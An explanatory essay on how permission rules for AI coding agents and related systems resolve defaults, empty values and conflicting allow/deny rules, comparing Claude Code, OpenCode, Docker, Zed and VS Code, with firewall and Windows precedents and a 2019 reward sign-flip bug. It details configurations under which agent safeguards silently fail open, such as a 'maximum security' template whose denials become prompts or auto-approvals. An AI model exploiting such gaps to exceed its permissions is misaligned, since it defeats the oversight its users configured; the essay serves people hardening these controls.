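Georgiev and colleagues had already found the opposite confusion in Lynx, a text-only web browser that relies on GnuTLS. Lynx called a different function, which returned a negative number for some problems, such as a missing certificate. For others, including a certificate that no trusted authority had signed, the function returned 0 and put the reason in a separate variable. Lynx read that variable only if the result was negative, so it never reached the warning its programmer had written for untrusted certificates of this kind.

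Some functions have three outcomes by design. ManKier's *gnutls_x509_crt_get_ca_status*, a manual page for another part of GnuTLS, describes a function that checks whether a certificate belongs to an authority. It returns a positive number for yes, 0 for no and a negative number for an error.

The same design would be risky in policy code for an agent. Suppose a function returns 1 if the recipient of an email is a colleague, 0 if not, and −1 if the company directory is unavailable. The rule "if the result is not 0, allow" works until the directory goes down, and then the agent can email anyone. The rule "if the result is 1, allow" avoids the problem because it allows an email only when the function has confirmed that the recipient is a colleague.

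### A reversed reward

A sign error can also reverse what a model learns. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training language models to write text that people would rate highly. People rated samples of the model's writing, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their ratings. The training then adjusted the language model to increase a score with two parts,

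R = r − βK,

where r is the predicted rating, K measures how far the model's writing has drifted from that of the original model, and β sets how much the drift counts. The penalty for drift keeps the text fluent, since a model that pursues only high ratings may end up producing nonsense that happens to score well.

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They note that this would usually produce incoherent text. Reversing the whole score gives −r + βK, which rewards the model for low ratings and for drifting away from normal language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their description fits a score of −r − βK, in which the penalty is reversed twice, and so keeps its original sign, while the rating is reversed only once. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible.

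The team had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. These instructions were correct, and the reward model had learned what the raters disliked, so the reversed score rewarded the language model for writing it. The language model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt a production line.

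## What happens when no rule matches

An agent's tools usually offer many more actions than its author writes rules for, and the default determines what happens to the rest. If the default is deny, the software refuses any action that no rule matches, so the author writes an allow list; if it is allow, the software permits those actions and the author writes a deny list.

Suppose the author of an email policy forgets that the agent can forward messages. Whether this matters depends on the default and on what the author would have chosen for forwarding:

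| The author would have chosen | Default deny | Default ask | Default allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | over-refusal | over-refusal | match |
| ask | over-refusal | match | over-permission |
| deny | match | over-permission | over-permission |

The software refuses any action missing from an allow list. Refusal is the strictest outcome, so if it is a mistake, the mistake is over-refusal. Software with a deny list allows any action missing from it, which is the most lenient outcome, so the only possible mistake is over-permission. If the software asks a person by default, asking may be too strict or too lenient, but the person sees the request and can often correct the mistake.

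Misjudging the default is worse than forgetting one action. An author might write a list that allows searching, drafting and emailing colleagues, believing that the software refuses everything else. If the software instead allows everything by default, the list has no effect, and the agent can also do everything the author wanted to stop. The reverse mistake, writing only a deny list for software that refuses by default, is easier to notice because the agent can't do anything.

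### The case for refusing by default

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic argument for default deny in 1975. They called the principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They argued that designers of a large system won't think carefully enough about every object, so it is safer to deny access to the ones they neglect. They also thought a cautious design should start from reasons to grant access rather than reasons to refuse it.

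Their last argument was that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse something, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in and lets insiders out only in an emergency.

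This argument is strong for missing rules but weaker for reversed ones. A reversed rule such as "Allow if the recipient is not a colleague" lets an agent email outsiders even if the software refuses everything else.

The usual objection to strict defaults is that they stop useful work, so people remove them. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, puts programs in units called pods and lets authors restrict each pod's connections. Its *Network Policies* warns that refusing all outgoing connections also blocks DNS, the service that looks up a server's address from its name. A program may then be unable to locate the one server its author allowed. A course on the coding agent OpenCode from the training company CodeSignal tells learners that they will rarely set a permission to "deny" because doing so often breaks the agent's ability to solve problems.

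Someone who keeps running into refusals or confirmation prompts may grant far more permission than the task needs, and agents make this easy. For example, in the Docker agent described in *Permissions*, a user who is asked for confirmation can press A to switch the default for the whole session from ask to allow, so that calls that match no rule run without asking.

The claim that a strict default drives people to broad grants is more a plausible prediction about behaviour than a measured result. Saltzer and Schroeder partly anticipated the problem, since another of their principles was that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine. If a strict default does have this effect, making narrow grants easier is a better remedy than switching to default allow, which would give everyone the broad grant from the start.

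### Not permitted and prohibited

If the default already refuses an action, a deny rule for it may seem redundant. The difference shows when somebody adds another rule.

In Amazon's cloud service, AWS, an action has an implicit deny if no policy allows it and an explicit deny if a policy prohibits it. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* illustrates this with a policy for the part of AWS that manages accounts and permissions. The policy allows actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List" and denies those whose names end in "Report". A user with this policy can't create new policies or generate a report on login credentials. If someone later adds a policy that allows both, the user can create policies but still can't generate the report.

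An action that is merely not permitted stays blocked until someone permits it. A prohibition also covers permissions that nobody has written yet.

An author who relies on the default can therefore lose a ban without anyone touching their file. Docker's agent combines two sets of permissions, one from the user's own settings, which cover every agent they run, and one that comes with a particular agent. Suppose a user never wants an agent to delete files. They allow `read_file` and choose the mode `restricted`, which refuses unmatched calls unless Docker considers them safe. The agent's attempts to delete files fail, so the user sees no need for a rule about deletion. Then they install another agent, whose author has allowed a tool called `delete_file`:

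| Tool | User's file | Agent's file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | allow | no rule | allow |
| `delete_file` | no rule | allow | allow |
| `send_email` | no rule | no rule | deny |

Docker combines the rules first and applies the default only to calls that still have no match. By then an allow rule covers `delete_file`, and neither file records that the user objected.

In Docker, an allow rule in an agent's file takes priority over the safety mode the user has chosen. Docker assures users that the agent's author can't override this mode, but that is true only of the mode setting itself. To make sure `delete_file` is blocked, the user has to put it on their own deny list, which works because Docker blocks any call that either the user's file or the agent's file denies.

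Software could instead evaluate each file separately and apply the stricter decision. The user's file would then block deletion without a deny rule, but it would also block everything else that only the agent's file allows.

AWS has a similar case. A resource can have its own policy, and if that policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, AWS allows the access despite an implicit deny in the user's policy.

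As of version 1.36, Kubernetes network policies contain only allow rules, and the rules from all policies that apply to a pod are combined. If one team's policy leaves out a connection and another team's policy for the same pod allows it, the first team can't write a deny rule to block it.

### Missing and empty values

Authors can also leave out part of a rule, and file formats disagree about what the gap means.

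Website owners use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors, such as search engine crawlers, to stay away from certain pages. `Disallow: /` covers the whole site, because a rule applies to every address that begins with its value, and every address on the site begins with a slash. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* gives `Disallow:` with no value the opposite meaning, which is that crawlers may retrieve everything. Someone who applied the general rule literally would expect a total ban, since any text can be said to begin with an empty string.

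A missing file also has two meanings. Under *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler may visit everything if the server answers that robots.txt is unavailable, for example with a 404 error. If the server fails, for example with a 500 error, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. The distinction is sensible because a site without the file has probably set no restrictions, while a broken server may have a file that the crawler can't see.

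Kubernetes distinguishes between a policy with no rules and a policy with an empty rule:

| Policy for incoming connections | What the pod accepts |
|---|---|
| No policy | everything |
| A policy with no rules | nothing, except from the machine it runs on |
| A policy with one empty rule, written `- {}` | everything |

The last two rows follow from the logic of an allow list. Write R for the list of rules and treat each rule r as a set of conditions. The policy allows a connection a if at least one rule has all its conditions met:

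allowed(a) ⇔ there is an r in R such that every condition c in r is true of a.

If the rule set R is empty, no connection gets in because there is no rule to match. A rule with no conditions lets every connection in, since there is nothing for a connection to fail.

However, Kubernetes doesn't apply this logic consistently to a rule's `from` field, which lists permitted sources. It treats an empty or missing `from` as matching every source, even though a connection has to match one of the listed sources and an empty list should therefore match nothing. An author who removes the last permitted source but keeps the rule opens it to everyone.

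A Kubernetes pod accepts all traffic until a network policy applies to it, and then accepts only what its policies allow. Adding the first allow rule therefore blocks most traffic. Deleting the only policy that applies to a pod removes the restrictions again, according to Red Hat's *Guide to Kubernetes ingress network policies*.

A Kubernetes network policy with no rules blocks only incoming connections unless `policyTypes` includes `Egress`, the Kubernetes term for outgoing traffic. Someone who writes such a policy to cut a pod off from the internet can therefore block traffic in the wrong direction and leave outgoing connections open.

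These forms confuse learners. In *K8s Network Policy*, a question on a training site's forum, SalBlr asked why a policy editor seemed to reverse the official documentation's forms for "deny all" and "allow all". Part of the answer was that the editor's version had no `policyTypes`.

Coding agents have the same problem with lists of MCP servers, the services that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to the security company PromptArmor, leaving out Claude Code's `allowedMcpServers` setting means no restrictions, while an empty list blocks every server. Another coding agent, Cline, has a setting for local servers called `allowedMCPServers`, which differs only in capitalization, but an empty list there means no restriction. An administrator who deletes the last entry to block the last server will therefore block every server in Claude Code but allow every local server in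 Cline.

Even within Claude Code, a missing list doesn't always remove restrictions. If `allowedChannelPlugins` is missing, Anthropic applies its own default list of approved plugins.

### When the answer is neither true nor false

Open Policy Agent is a program that makes policy decisions for other software. In its policy language, Rego, a rule can have no value. For example, the rule `allow if input.admin == true` makes `allow` true for an administrator and undefined, rather than false, for anyone else.

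Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* shows what the other software receives. If the decision is undefined, the reply reports success but contains no result, only an empty object, `{}`. What happens next depends on how the programmer wrote the check:

| Check in the receiving software | `allow` is true | `allow` is false | `allow` is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the action only if the result is true | runs | refused | refused |
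| Refuse the action only if the result is false | runs | refused | runs |

The two checks look equivalent if you assume the answer is always yes or no. But with the second, a policy meant to allow only administrators lets everybody through. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) lists this as a recurring failure in Rego written by language models, and notes that a syntax check won't reveal it.

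Adding a deny rule inside the policy may not help. An author might write `deny if allow != true` to catch everyone the first rule doesn't allow. But if `allow` is undefined, the comparison is undefined too, as Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains, so `deny` never becomes true for those people.

Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* fixes this with the line `default allow := false`, which replaces undefined with false. Both checks in the table then refuse the action, and the deny rule works too. However, any allow rule that matches will override the default. If a model translates a written ban into Rego and produces this line without a deny rule, a matching allow rule can still permit the banned action.

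Open Policy Agent can also simplify a policy using the facts it already has and return the conditions that remain. If the policy can never allow the request, the reply contains no `queries` field. If the policy always allows it, the field contains an empty set of conditions. If a programmer assumes that a missing field means no conditions remain, their code will allow requests that the policy can never allow.

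### What agents do with an unmatched action

Agents also differ in what they do by default. In Claude Code, the type of tool determines whether a call needs approval, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Docker lets the user choose among four modes. It labels a call safe if, for example, the call runs `ls` or uses a tool marked as read-only, destructive if the call runs something like `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and unknown otherwise.

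| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strict` | ask | ask | ask |
| `balanced` | allow | ask | ask |
| `restricted` | allow | deny | deny |
| `autonomous` | allow | allow | allow |

`strict` doesn't refuse anything by itself, though its name suggests it blocks the most. Someone who picks it to prevent deletions will get a prompt, and a user can approve the deletion. `restricted` refuses the deletion, but it runs safe calls that `strict` would ask about. If nobody chooses a mode, read-only tools run and everything else needs confirmation.

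In Docker, the mode can also override a rule. If an agent's file requires a prompt before `git push` but the user chooses `autonomous` mode, the push runs without one. In `strict` mode, the rule is redundant because Docker would prompt anyway. An author who wants to guarantee that a command is blocked has to write a deny rule.

OpenCode's documented default can mislead because it never applies. *Permissions* states that OpenCode asks if no rule matches, but every OpenCode agent starts with a built-in rule that allows all actions on all resources, so some rule always matches. Someone who has read only the documented default could reasonably expect the agent to ask before doing anything they haven't listed. To get that behaviour, they have to begin their own rules with one that makes OpenCode ask about every action.

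The built-in rules have also changed between versions. In version 1, OpenCode asked before accessing folders outside the project and refused to read `.env` files, which often contain passwords. In the early documentation for version 2, it asked about both. In the later documentation, it still asks about `.env` files but allows access to outside folders without a prompt. If an author never wrote a rule about outside folders, their agent may have stopped asking before editing them, even though the author's file hasn't changed. A rule that sets `external_directory` to `ask` restores the prompt.

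"Ask" also works as intended only when someone is there to answer. According to OpenCode's early version 2 documentation, a run with no user present rejects permission requests, so "ask" becomes "deny". If the user starts the run with `--auto`, OpenCode approves the requests instead, and "ask" becomes "allow".

The code editor Zed has made its default easier to find. Until version 0.224.0, a true/false setting called `always_allow_tool_actions` controlled approval. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes its replacement, a setting named `default` whose value is an effect such as `allow`. An author can now look in the file containing the rules to see what happens to unlisted actions.

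## When an allow rule and a deny rule both match

The default only matters if no rule matches an action. Often several rules match, and their effects disagree. Suppose an author writes three rules for a coding agent that uses the version control program git:

- allow `git *`
- ask `git push *`
- deny `git push --force *`

The author wants the agent to use git freely, ask before it pushes (uploads its changes to a shared server), and never force a push, which can overwrite other people's work. A forced push matches all three patterns, so whether it runs depends on which rule takes precedence. These three rules can produce four different sets of results across five current agents.

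### How software picks an effect

Most systems use one of four procedures or a mixture of them:

```
M = the rules that match the action, in the order written
if M is empty: return the default

deny first:     return the strictest effect in M
first match:    return the effect of the first rule in M
last match:     return the effect of the last rule in M
most specific:  return the effect of the narrowest rule in M
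```

Under a deny-first policy, a matching deny rule overrides any matching allow rule, regardless of their order. An author can therefore reorder the rules or split the file in two without changing any outcome. Adding a deny rule can only make the policy stricter, and an action that a deny rule blocks stays blocked no matter which allow rules are added later.

Rule order matters under both first match and last match, but the two need opposite layouts. Exceptions go above the general rule under first match, because the software stops at the first rule that fits, and below it under last match. Firewalls traditionally use first match, and so does the agent library documented in *heartbit-core 2026.507.3*. Someone who learned to write rules for one of these systems will tend to put them in reverse order in OpenCode, which uses last match.

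The most-specific procedure avoids this problem. *Specificity scores*, which explains the design of Seal's permission system, argues that first match breaks down as a file grows, because authors can't remember whether they put the broad rule above or below the narrow one. In Seal, a narrow rule that allows an action without prompting outranks a broad rule that prompts, regardless of their order.

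But software needs a way to measure how specific a pattern is. That is easy for the git rules, since every forced push is a push and every push is a git command. It is harder when two patterns only partly overlap. For example, the command `rm notes.txt --verbose` matches both a rule that denies `rm *` and a rule that allows `* --verbose`, and neither pattern is a narrower version of the other. If the software treats the longer pattern as more specific, it follows the allow rule and the command deletes the file. Using the stricter effect to break ties wouldn't help, because the patterns differ in length and there is no tie.

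XACML, the access-rule language from the grading example, lets the policy's author choose the procedure for resolving these conflicts. Its combining algorithms include deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable. Another, only-one-applicable, returns an error if more than one policy applies to a request. Changing one line from deny-overrides to permit-overrides reverses the outcome of every conflict between a permission and a ban. Cedar, Amazon's policy language, has a fixed procedure in which a matching ban always prevails.

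Many agents combine procedures for resolving conflicts between rules. In version 2 of OpenCode, a single operation, such as a patch that changes three files, can involve several resources. OpenCode finds the last matching rule for each file, then applies the strictest of the three effects to the whole patch. The patch could therefore fail because of one file, even though the rule for the other two allows the edit.

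### The same three rules in five agents

The table shows what happens to three commands if the author translates the git rules into each agent's format. For OpenCode it shows two of the possible orders.

| Agent | Procedure | `git status` | `git push origin main` | `git push --force origin main` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the author intended | | allow | ask | deny |
| Claude Code | deny, ask, allow | allow | ask | deny |
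| Zed | deny, confirm, allow | allow | ask | deny |
| Docker's agent | deny, allow, ask | allow | **allow** | deny |
| OpenCode, broadest rule first | last match | allow | ask | deny |
| OpenCode, broadest rule last | last match | allow | **allow** | **allow** |
| VS Code | ask, allow | allow | ask | **ask** |

Claude Code produces the intended results because it checks rules from the strictest effect to the most lenient. Anthropic states that the first matching rule determines the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific.

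Zed ranks the effects the same way, but its list names are less accurate. Of the three, only `always_deny` is fully accurate. A match in `always_allow` doesn't always allow the action, because a match in `always_deny` or `always_confirm` overrides it. A match in `always_confirm` doesn't always lead to a confirmation prompt, because a match in `always_deny` blocks the action without one.

An earlier version of Zed's code had a more drastic exception: turning on `always_allow_tool_actions` bypassed every other check, including the deny patterns. Its replacement, `default`, ranks below all the patterns, so an author's deny patterns still apply when `default` is set to `allow`. Zed also has a "Test Your Rules" checker that shows authors how the software treats a particular input.

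Docker's agent checks allow rules before ask rules. If the allow list contains `git *`, an ordinary `git push` runs without a prompt, even if an ask rule also matches it. Docker documents that an ask rule does not override a matching allow rule, and that anyone who needs confirmation should narrow or remove the allow rule. Docker's sample file has `git push*` in its ask list, and the prompt can appear because the file's allow list has no broader git pattern.

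Docker's order is reasonable if "allow" means that the user has already approved something. Asking again would then be a nuisance, and "ask" would be useful mainly for actions nobody has decided about. But the git author thinks of "ask" as a restriction on part of what they allowed. "Ask" can have either meaning, and only the order of evaluation shows which one the software uses.

The conflict can also arise between two files that are each correct, because Docker merges them before it evaluates the rules. If the agent's author requires confirmation for `git push*` but the user has allowed `git *` for all their agents, pushes run without confirmation. An author can keep the prompt without removing the broad allow rule by writing a `tool_guard` hook. Docker runs this program before it checks any of the lists, and the program can require a fresh confirmation.

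VS Code's terminal setting has only `true` (approve automatically) and `false` (require approval), so the author can't use it to express the third effect, refusal. `false` takes precedence over both `true` and an approval for the session, so an ordinary push prompts for approval as intended. A forced push also prompts, and refusing it requires another mechanism, such as a `preToolUse` hook, which can block a tool call.

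OpenCode produces either the best or the worst results in the table. The three rules can be in six different orders:

| Order in the file | Ordinary push | Forced push |
|---|---|---|
| allow, ask, deny | ask | deny |
| allow, deny, ask | ask | ask |
| deny, allow, ask | ask | ask |
| ask, allow, deny | allow | deny |
| ask, deny, allow | allow | allow |
| deny, ask, allow | allow | allow |

Only the first order does what the author wants. The last order looks the most careful because it begins with the ban and ends with the permission, which is also the order in which Claude Code evaluates its lists. In OpenCode, however, it lets the agent force-push without asking. The same file would be correct in a tool that applies the first matching rule.

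`git status` runs in every version, so testing the rules with a harmless command doesn't show whether their order is right. Testing with an ordinary push is better, but two of the orders that pass that test handle a forced push incorrectly.

### Exceptions to a ban

The git rules begin with a broad permission and narrow it. Authors also do the reverse, banning a group of actions and then permitting one of them. Take the earlier example of denying `aws *` and allowing `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored data:

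| Agent | `aws s3 ls` | Other `aws` commands |
|---|---|---|
| What the author intended | allow | deny |
| Claude Code | deny | deny |
| Zed | deny | deny |
| Docker's agent | deny | deny |
| OpenCode, deny rule first | allow | deny |
| OpenCode, allow rule first | deny | deny |
| VS Code | ask | ask |

The exception takes effect only in OpenCode, and only if it comes after the ban. It would also take effect under first match if it came before the ban, and under the most-specific procedure in either position.

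Claude Code, Zed and Docker's agent gave different results for the git rules, but they agree here because all three give deny rules priority. In a similar example from Docker, an agent can't run `sudo apt update` even though its file allows it, because the user's own settings deny `sudo*` (commands run with administrator rights).

In Claude Code, an allow rule can't make an exception to an ask rule either. If an author writes an ask rule for `git push *` and an allow rule for `git push origin docs`, Claude Code still prompts before pushing the `docs` branch.

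These mistakes are over-refusals, so the author will probably notice them as soon as the agent tries to list the data. The choice of fix matters more. The obvious fix in Claude Code is to delete the ban on `aws *` and keep the allow rule. Other `aws` commands then cause a prompt in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses them in `dontAsk` mode, but nothing in the file would override a later rule that allows `aws *`. A hook that refuses every `aws` command except `aws s3 ls` would keep both the ban and the exception.

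Supporters of deny first can reply that this rigidity is intentional. A company that bans a command wants the ban to stay in force whatever rules its staff add later. Last match can't guarantee that, because an allow rule below a ban has the same form whether the author intended an exception or made a mistake.

OpenCode version 2 has a separate mechanism for firm bans, called a policy. A policy applies after all the ordered rules and any approvals the user has saved. It can turn "allow" or "ask" into "deny" but never grants access, so its position relative to the other rules doesn't matter. Someone writing rules can therefore write exceptions as ordered rules and firm bans as policies.

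### A template whose denials only ask

*OpenCode Permissions Configuration Expert*, a web page with ready-made settings, offers a template called "Production-Safe (Maximum Security)" that has its shell command rules in the wrong order. The first nine rules deny patterns including `rm *`, which deletes files, `mkfs *`, which formats a disk, and `sudo *`. The tenth and last rule is `"*": "ask"`.

OpenCode applies the last matching rule in the format this template uses, and it recommends putting the catch-all `*` first. The template's final entry matches every command, so it overrides all nine denials. Someone who installs the template to block deletion gets a prompt before each deletion instead. The template's ban on access to folders outside the project still works because it is under a separate heading.

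A person can refuse at the prompt, but OpenCode's `--auto` option turns "ask" into "allow". People who use `--auto` rely on their deny rules to stop dangerous commands, yet with this template OpenCode would run all nine kinds without asking. It would refuse them if the catch-all were at the top.

The page's other templates also put the catch-all last, with different results. The one for a read-only agent allows seven harmless commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, and ends with `"*": "deny"`. If the last matching rule wins, the agent can't run any shell commands, and its user would discover the mistake within minutes. In the template for ordinary coding, the final "ask" overrides permissions as well as bans, so even `git status` causes a prompt. The mistake is hardest to notice in use in the "maximum security" template, because prompts before risky commands look like a security feature.

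The template may have been correct when its author wrote it. OpenCode's docs from before 2026 included a file with `"git push": "ask"` followed by `"*": "allow"` and described it as requiring approval for pushes. They also stated that a specific rule can override the wildcard. A function in OpenCode's code could make this work by sorting the patterns from shortest to longest and taking the last match. The longest matching pattern then takes precedence regardless of the written order, so `rm *` always overrides the one-character pattern `*`.

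OpenCode then changed how it evaluates permissions. Its release notes for version 1.1.1, which overhauled the permission system, included examples with the catch-all last. One allowed `npm *` and `git *`, denied `rm *` and ended with `"*": "ask"`. The notes for the next release, 1.1.2, list a fix that made permission evaluation "use rule-based matching instead of wildcard patterns". The written order probably began to matter with that release, which Learn OpenCode's *v1.1.2* (2026) dates to 5 January 2026.

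The template's page has no date, and its explanation doesn't show whether it describes the old procedure or the new one. The page says that specific commands override wildcards, which was true of the old procedure, and that the last matching rule applies, which is true of the new one. These two rules give the same result only if the template lists specific commands last, and none of the templates does.

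If someone installed the template before the change and later updated OpenCode, the template's nine denials would have become prompts without any edit to the file. The rules and their author's intention stayed the same, but OpenCode changed how it applies the rules.

### When the software loses the order

Last match also depends on the software preserving the order in which the author wrote the rules. Version 1 of OpenCode stores them as named entries in an object in JSON, a common format for settings. The JSON standard describes an object as an unordered collection, so programs don't have to keep the order, though many do. One agent library that reads rules in this style uses the most-specific procedure because its JSON reader doesn't preserve the order by default. The same file can therefore give different results in two programs that both read it without errors. Version 2 of OpenCode uses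 a JSON array, which is an ordered list.

OpenCode had a bug of this kind when it combined settings files. As asuffield (2026), in *fix*, explained, merging the permission objects silently discarded the order that users had written. Suppose a user's own file and a project's file contain these rules:

| File | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| User's file | ask `*` | allow `git push *` |
| Project's file | deny `*` | allow `npm test` |

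The user's file and the project's file both have an entry for `*`. A typical merge keeps that entry in its original place at the top and changes its value from "ask" to "deny". The user's `allow git push *` then comes after the ban, so a push matches it last and runs. If the software instead read all the project's rules after the user's, the push would match the project's `deny *` last, and the software would refuse it.

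OpenCode merged the fix on 12 May 2026. It keeps each file's rules as a separate layer and applies the layers in sequence. A commenter on the change warned that rules spread over several global settings files could still lose their order.

Even with the layers intact, a later file can weaken an earlier one. OpenCode reads an agent's own rules after the shared ones. If the shared rules deny `rm *` and the agent's rules begin with "ask" for every shell command, an `rm` command from that agent prompts the user instead of being blocked. The agent's author followed the advice to put the catch-all first, but it still comes after the shared rules. In Docker's agent, the shared ban would remain in force.

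Another OpenCode user reported the opposite failure. Their agent's file denied everything with a top-level `"*": "deny"` and then allowed edits under `src/`. According to the documented procedure, the agent should have been able to edit those files, but OpenCode blocked every edit. Writing `edit: "allow"` without a path did override the ban. A bug like this looks the same as a misplaced rule, so the user had to rule out their own mistake before blaming the software.

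Kilo's *Agent Permissions*, the documentation for another coding agent that uses last match, warns about misplaced catch-all rules. Its example file allows `uv *`, which covers commands for a Python project manager, and then sets `*` to ask, so `uv` commands still cause a prompt. If a rule seems to have no effect, the documentation suggests looking for a later catch-all. This advice will mostly reach people whose allow rules failed, because an unexpected prompt leads them to look for the cause. When a later catch-all overrides a deny rule and allows the command, no prompt appears to alert the user.

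Deny first and similar procedures produce complaints too. In *[Feedback/Bug] Permission Implicit Coverage (write_file overriding explicit read_file)*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a user wanted an agent to read files freely but ask before changing them, so they put reading on the "Always Allow" list and writing on the "Always Ask" list. In that product, a rule about writing to a path also covers reading from it. When the agent read a file, both rules matched and the software applied "ask", so the user got constant prompts. They asked for an explicit rule about reading to outrank one that only covers reading by implication. This conflict is hard to foresee because the two rules name different actions.

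### Rules that can never apply

The nine denials in the template have no effect on any command. Firewalls can have the same mistake, because a firewall compares each packet of network traffic with a list of rules and normally applies the first one that matches. In *Modeling and Management of Firewall Policies*, Al-Shaer and Hamed developed methods for finding mistakes in these lists, and argued that anyone adding or changing a rule must analyse how it relates to the others before deciding where to put it.

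Shadowing is one mistake in firewall rules. Alicea (2021), in *Misconfiguration in Firewalls and Network Access Controls*, quotes the standard definition that a rule is shadowed if an earlier rule matches every packet it would match, so the firewall never activates it. For example, a firewall might first allow all traffic from the office and then deny traffic from the office to the payroll server. The second rule is shadowed, so everybody in the office can reach the payroll server.

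The idea carries over to the other procedures. Write m(r) for the set of actions that rule r matches, and number the rules r₁ to rₙ from top to bottom. Rule rᵢ can never decide an outcome if

- under first match, m(rᵢ) ⊆ m(r₁) ∪ … ∪ m(rᵢ₋₁)
- under last match, m(rᵢ) ⊆ m(rᵢ₊₁) ∪ … ∪ m(rₙ)

A rule rᵢ is unreachable if the rules that the software considers first already cover everything it matches. Under deny first, an allow rule is unreachable if the deny and ask rules together cover it, wherever they are in the file. In Docker's agent, an ask rule is unreachable if the deny and allow rules together cover it, as happened to `git push *`.

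The union in these formulas matters because several rules can together cover a later rule that none of them covers alone. For example, if one firewall rule covers the lower half of a company's addresses and another covers the upper half, a third rule for the whole company can never apply. Al-Shaer and Hamed's method compares rules in pairs, so it would miss this case. Later tools also check combinations of rules.

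An unreachable rule is redundant but harmless if the rules that cover it have the same effect, though it can start to matter if someone deletes one of them. If the effects differ, the author almost certainly expected a different result, because nobody has a reason to write a ban that can't block anything.

Alicea also lists correlation among the most common firewall mistakes. Correlated rules have different effects and overlap only partly, like `rm *` and `* --verbose`. A search for unreachable rules won't find the problem because each rule can still apply to some actions, but swapping their order changes the result for actions that match both.

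Experienced people make these mistakes. Al-Shaer and Hamed found anomalies in firewall policies that several administrators had worked on. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) extended the analysis to networks with several firewalls, where rules on different devices can conflict. Agents have the same difficulty when their rules come from separate user, project and administrator files.

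Security managers report that nobody wants to risk deleting an old firewall rule, so administrators fix each new problem by adding another rule. The effect of a rule added at the bottom of the file depends on the matching procedure. Under first match, any matching rule above it takes precedence, so the new rule may have no effect. Under last match, it can override any rule above it. Under deny first, a new ban works immediately, but a new permission works only where no stricter rule matches.

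Software can find unreachable rules without knowing what the author intended, because it needs only the patterns, the effects and the procedure. Anthropic added warnings about these rules in version 2.1.3 of Claude Code, showing where each rule came from and how to fix it. But an unreachable rule in Claude Code is usually a permission covered by a stricter rule, and the author would probably notice the refusal or extra prompt without a warning. The same warning would be more useful in an agent that uses last match, where the unreachable rule can be a ban. Each of the five wrong orders of the git rules in OpenCode leaves at least one rule unreachable, so this check would catch them all.

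## Experiments on which precedence rule authors get right

Someone who knows a precedence procedure can predict its results, but many people write rules without knowing it. To measure how much the procedure matters, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, gave people the same tasks under two different procedures. The rules controlled access to files on a simulated Windows server, and in each task an allow rule and a deny rule both matched.

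### Two procedures on one file server

Windows administrators can write a rule for one person or a group, and for one file or a folder. If two conflicting rules cover the same files, Windows follows the one that denies access. If one rule covers a smaller set of files than the other, Windows follows the narrower rule. Denying access to a group therefore overrides allowing access to one of its members, but allowing access to a file overrides denying access to its folder.

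Reeder and colleagues proposed a procedure, specific-first for short, that applies the narrower rule for people as well as for files. If neither rule is narrower overall, it applies the deny rule. This can happen when one rule names a person and a whole folder while the other names a group and a single file. Specific-first settles a conflict like the one between `rm *` and `* --verbose` more safely than choosing the longer pattern does.

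The participants were 54 students of science, engineering or mathematics who used computers daily but had never administered a system. They worked in three groups of 18:

- specific-first, shown in a grid
- the Windows procedure, shown in the same grid
- the Windows procedure, shown in Windows' own dialog

The grid has people and groups along the top and files down the side. The colour of each square shows the effective permission, green for allowed and red for refused, and clicking a square writes a rule for that person and file. The Windows dialog lists rules instead, and it takes three clicks to see the effective permissions.

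The second group separates the effect of the display from the effect of the procedure. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) explains that an earlier experiment with the grid had also changed the procedure so that the newest rule took precedence, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had helped.

Each participant played a teaching assistant looking after a music department's file server, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Training took about ten minutes. The experimenter explained that effective permissions can differ from the rules because of the way rules combine, but did not explain how Windows or specific-first combines them. Participants then did 12 tasks, six of which compared the procedures. An answer counted as correct only if it achieved the goal without unnecessary changes to anyone's access.

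On those six tasks, people using specific-first were right 70.4% of the time. With the Windows procedure, they were right 41.7% of the time in the grid and 33.3% in the dialog. The new display accounts for 8.4 points of the improvement and the new procedure for 28.7. The test of these overall figures appears to count each person's six attempts as if they came from six people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Comparisons within a single task avoid this problem because each person counts once.

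### Jana and Kent

In the Jana task, a teaching assistant complains that she can't edit a handout. She belongs to two groups, one allowed to use the file and one banned from using it. Both procedures deny her access at first, because neither group is narrower than the other.

Under specific-first, clicking Jana's red square creates an allow rule for her alone, which overrides the group's ban because it is narrower, and the square turns green. Under the Windows procedure, the same click creates the same rule, but the group's ban overrides it and the square stays red. To let Jana in, the participant has to take her out of the banned group, which may change her access to other files, or remove the group's ban, which may let in the other members. Using the same grid, 89% of participants succeeded with specific-first and 11% with the Windows procedure.

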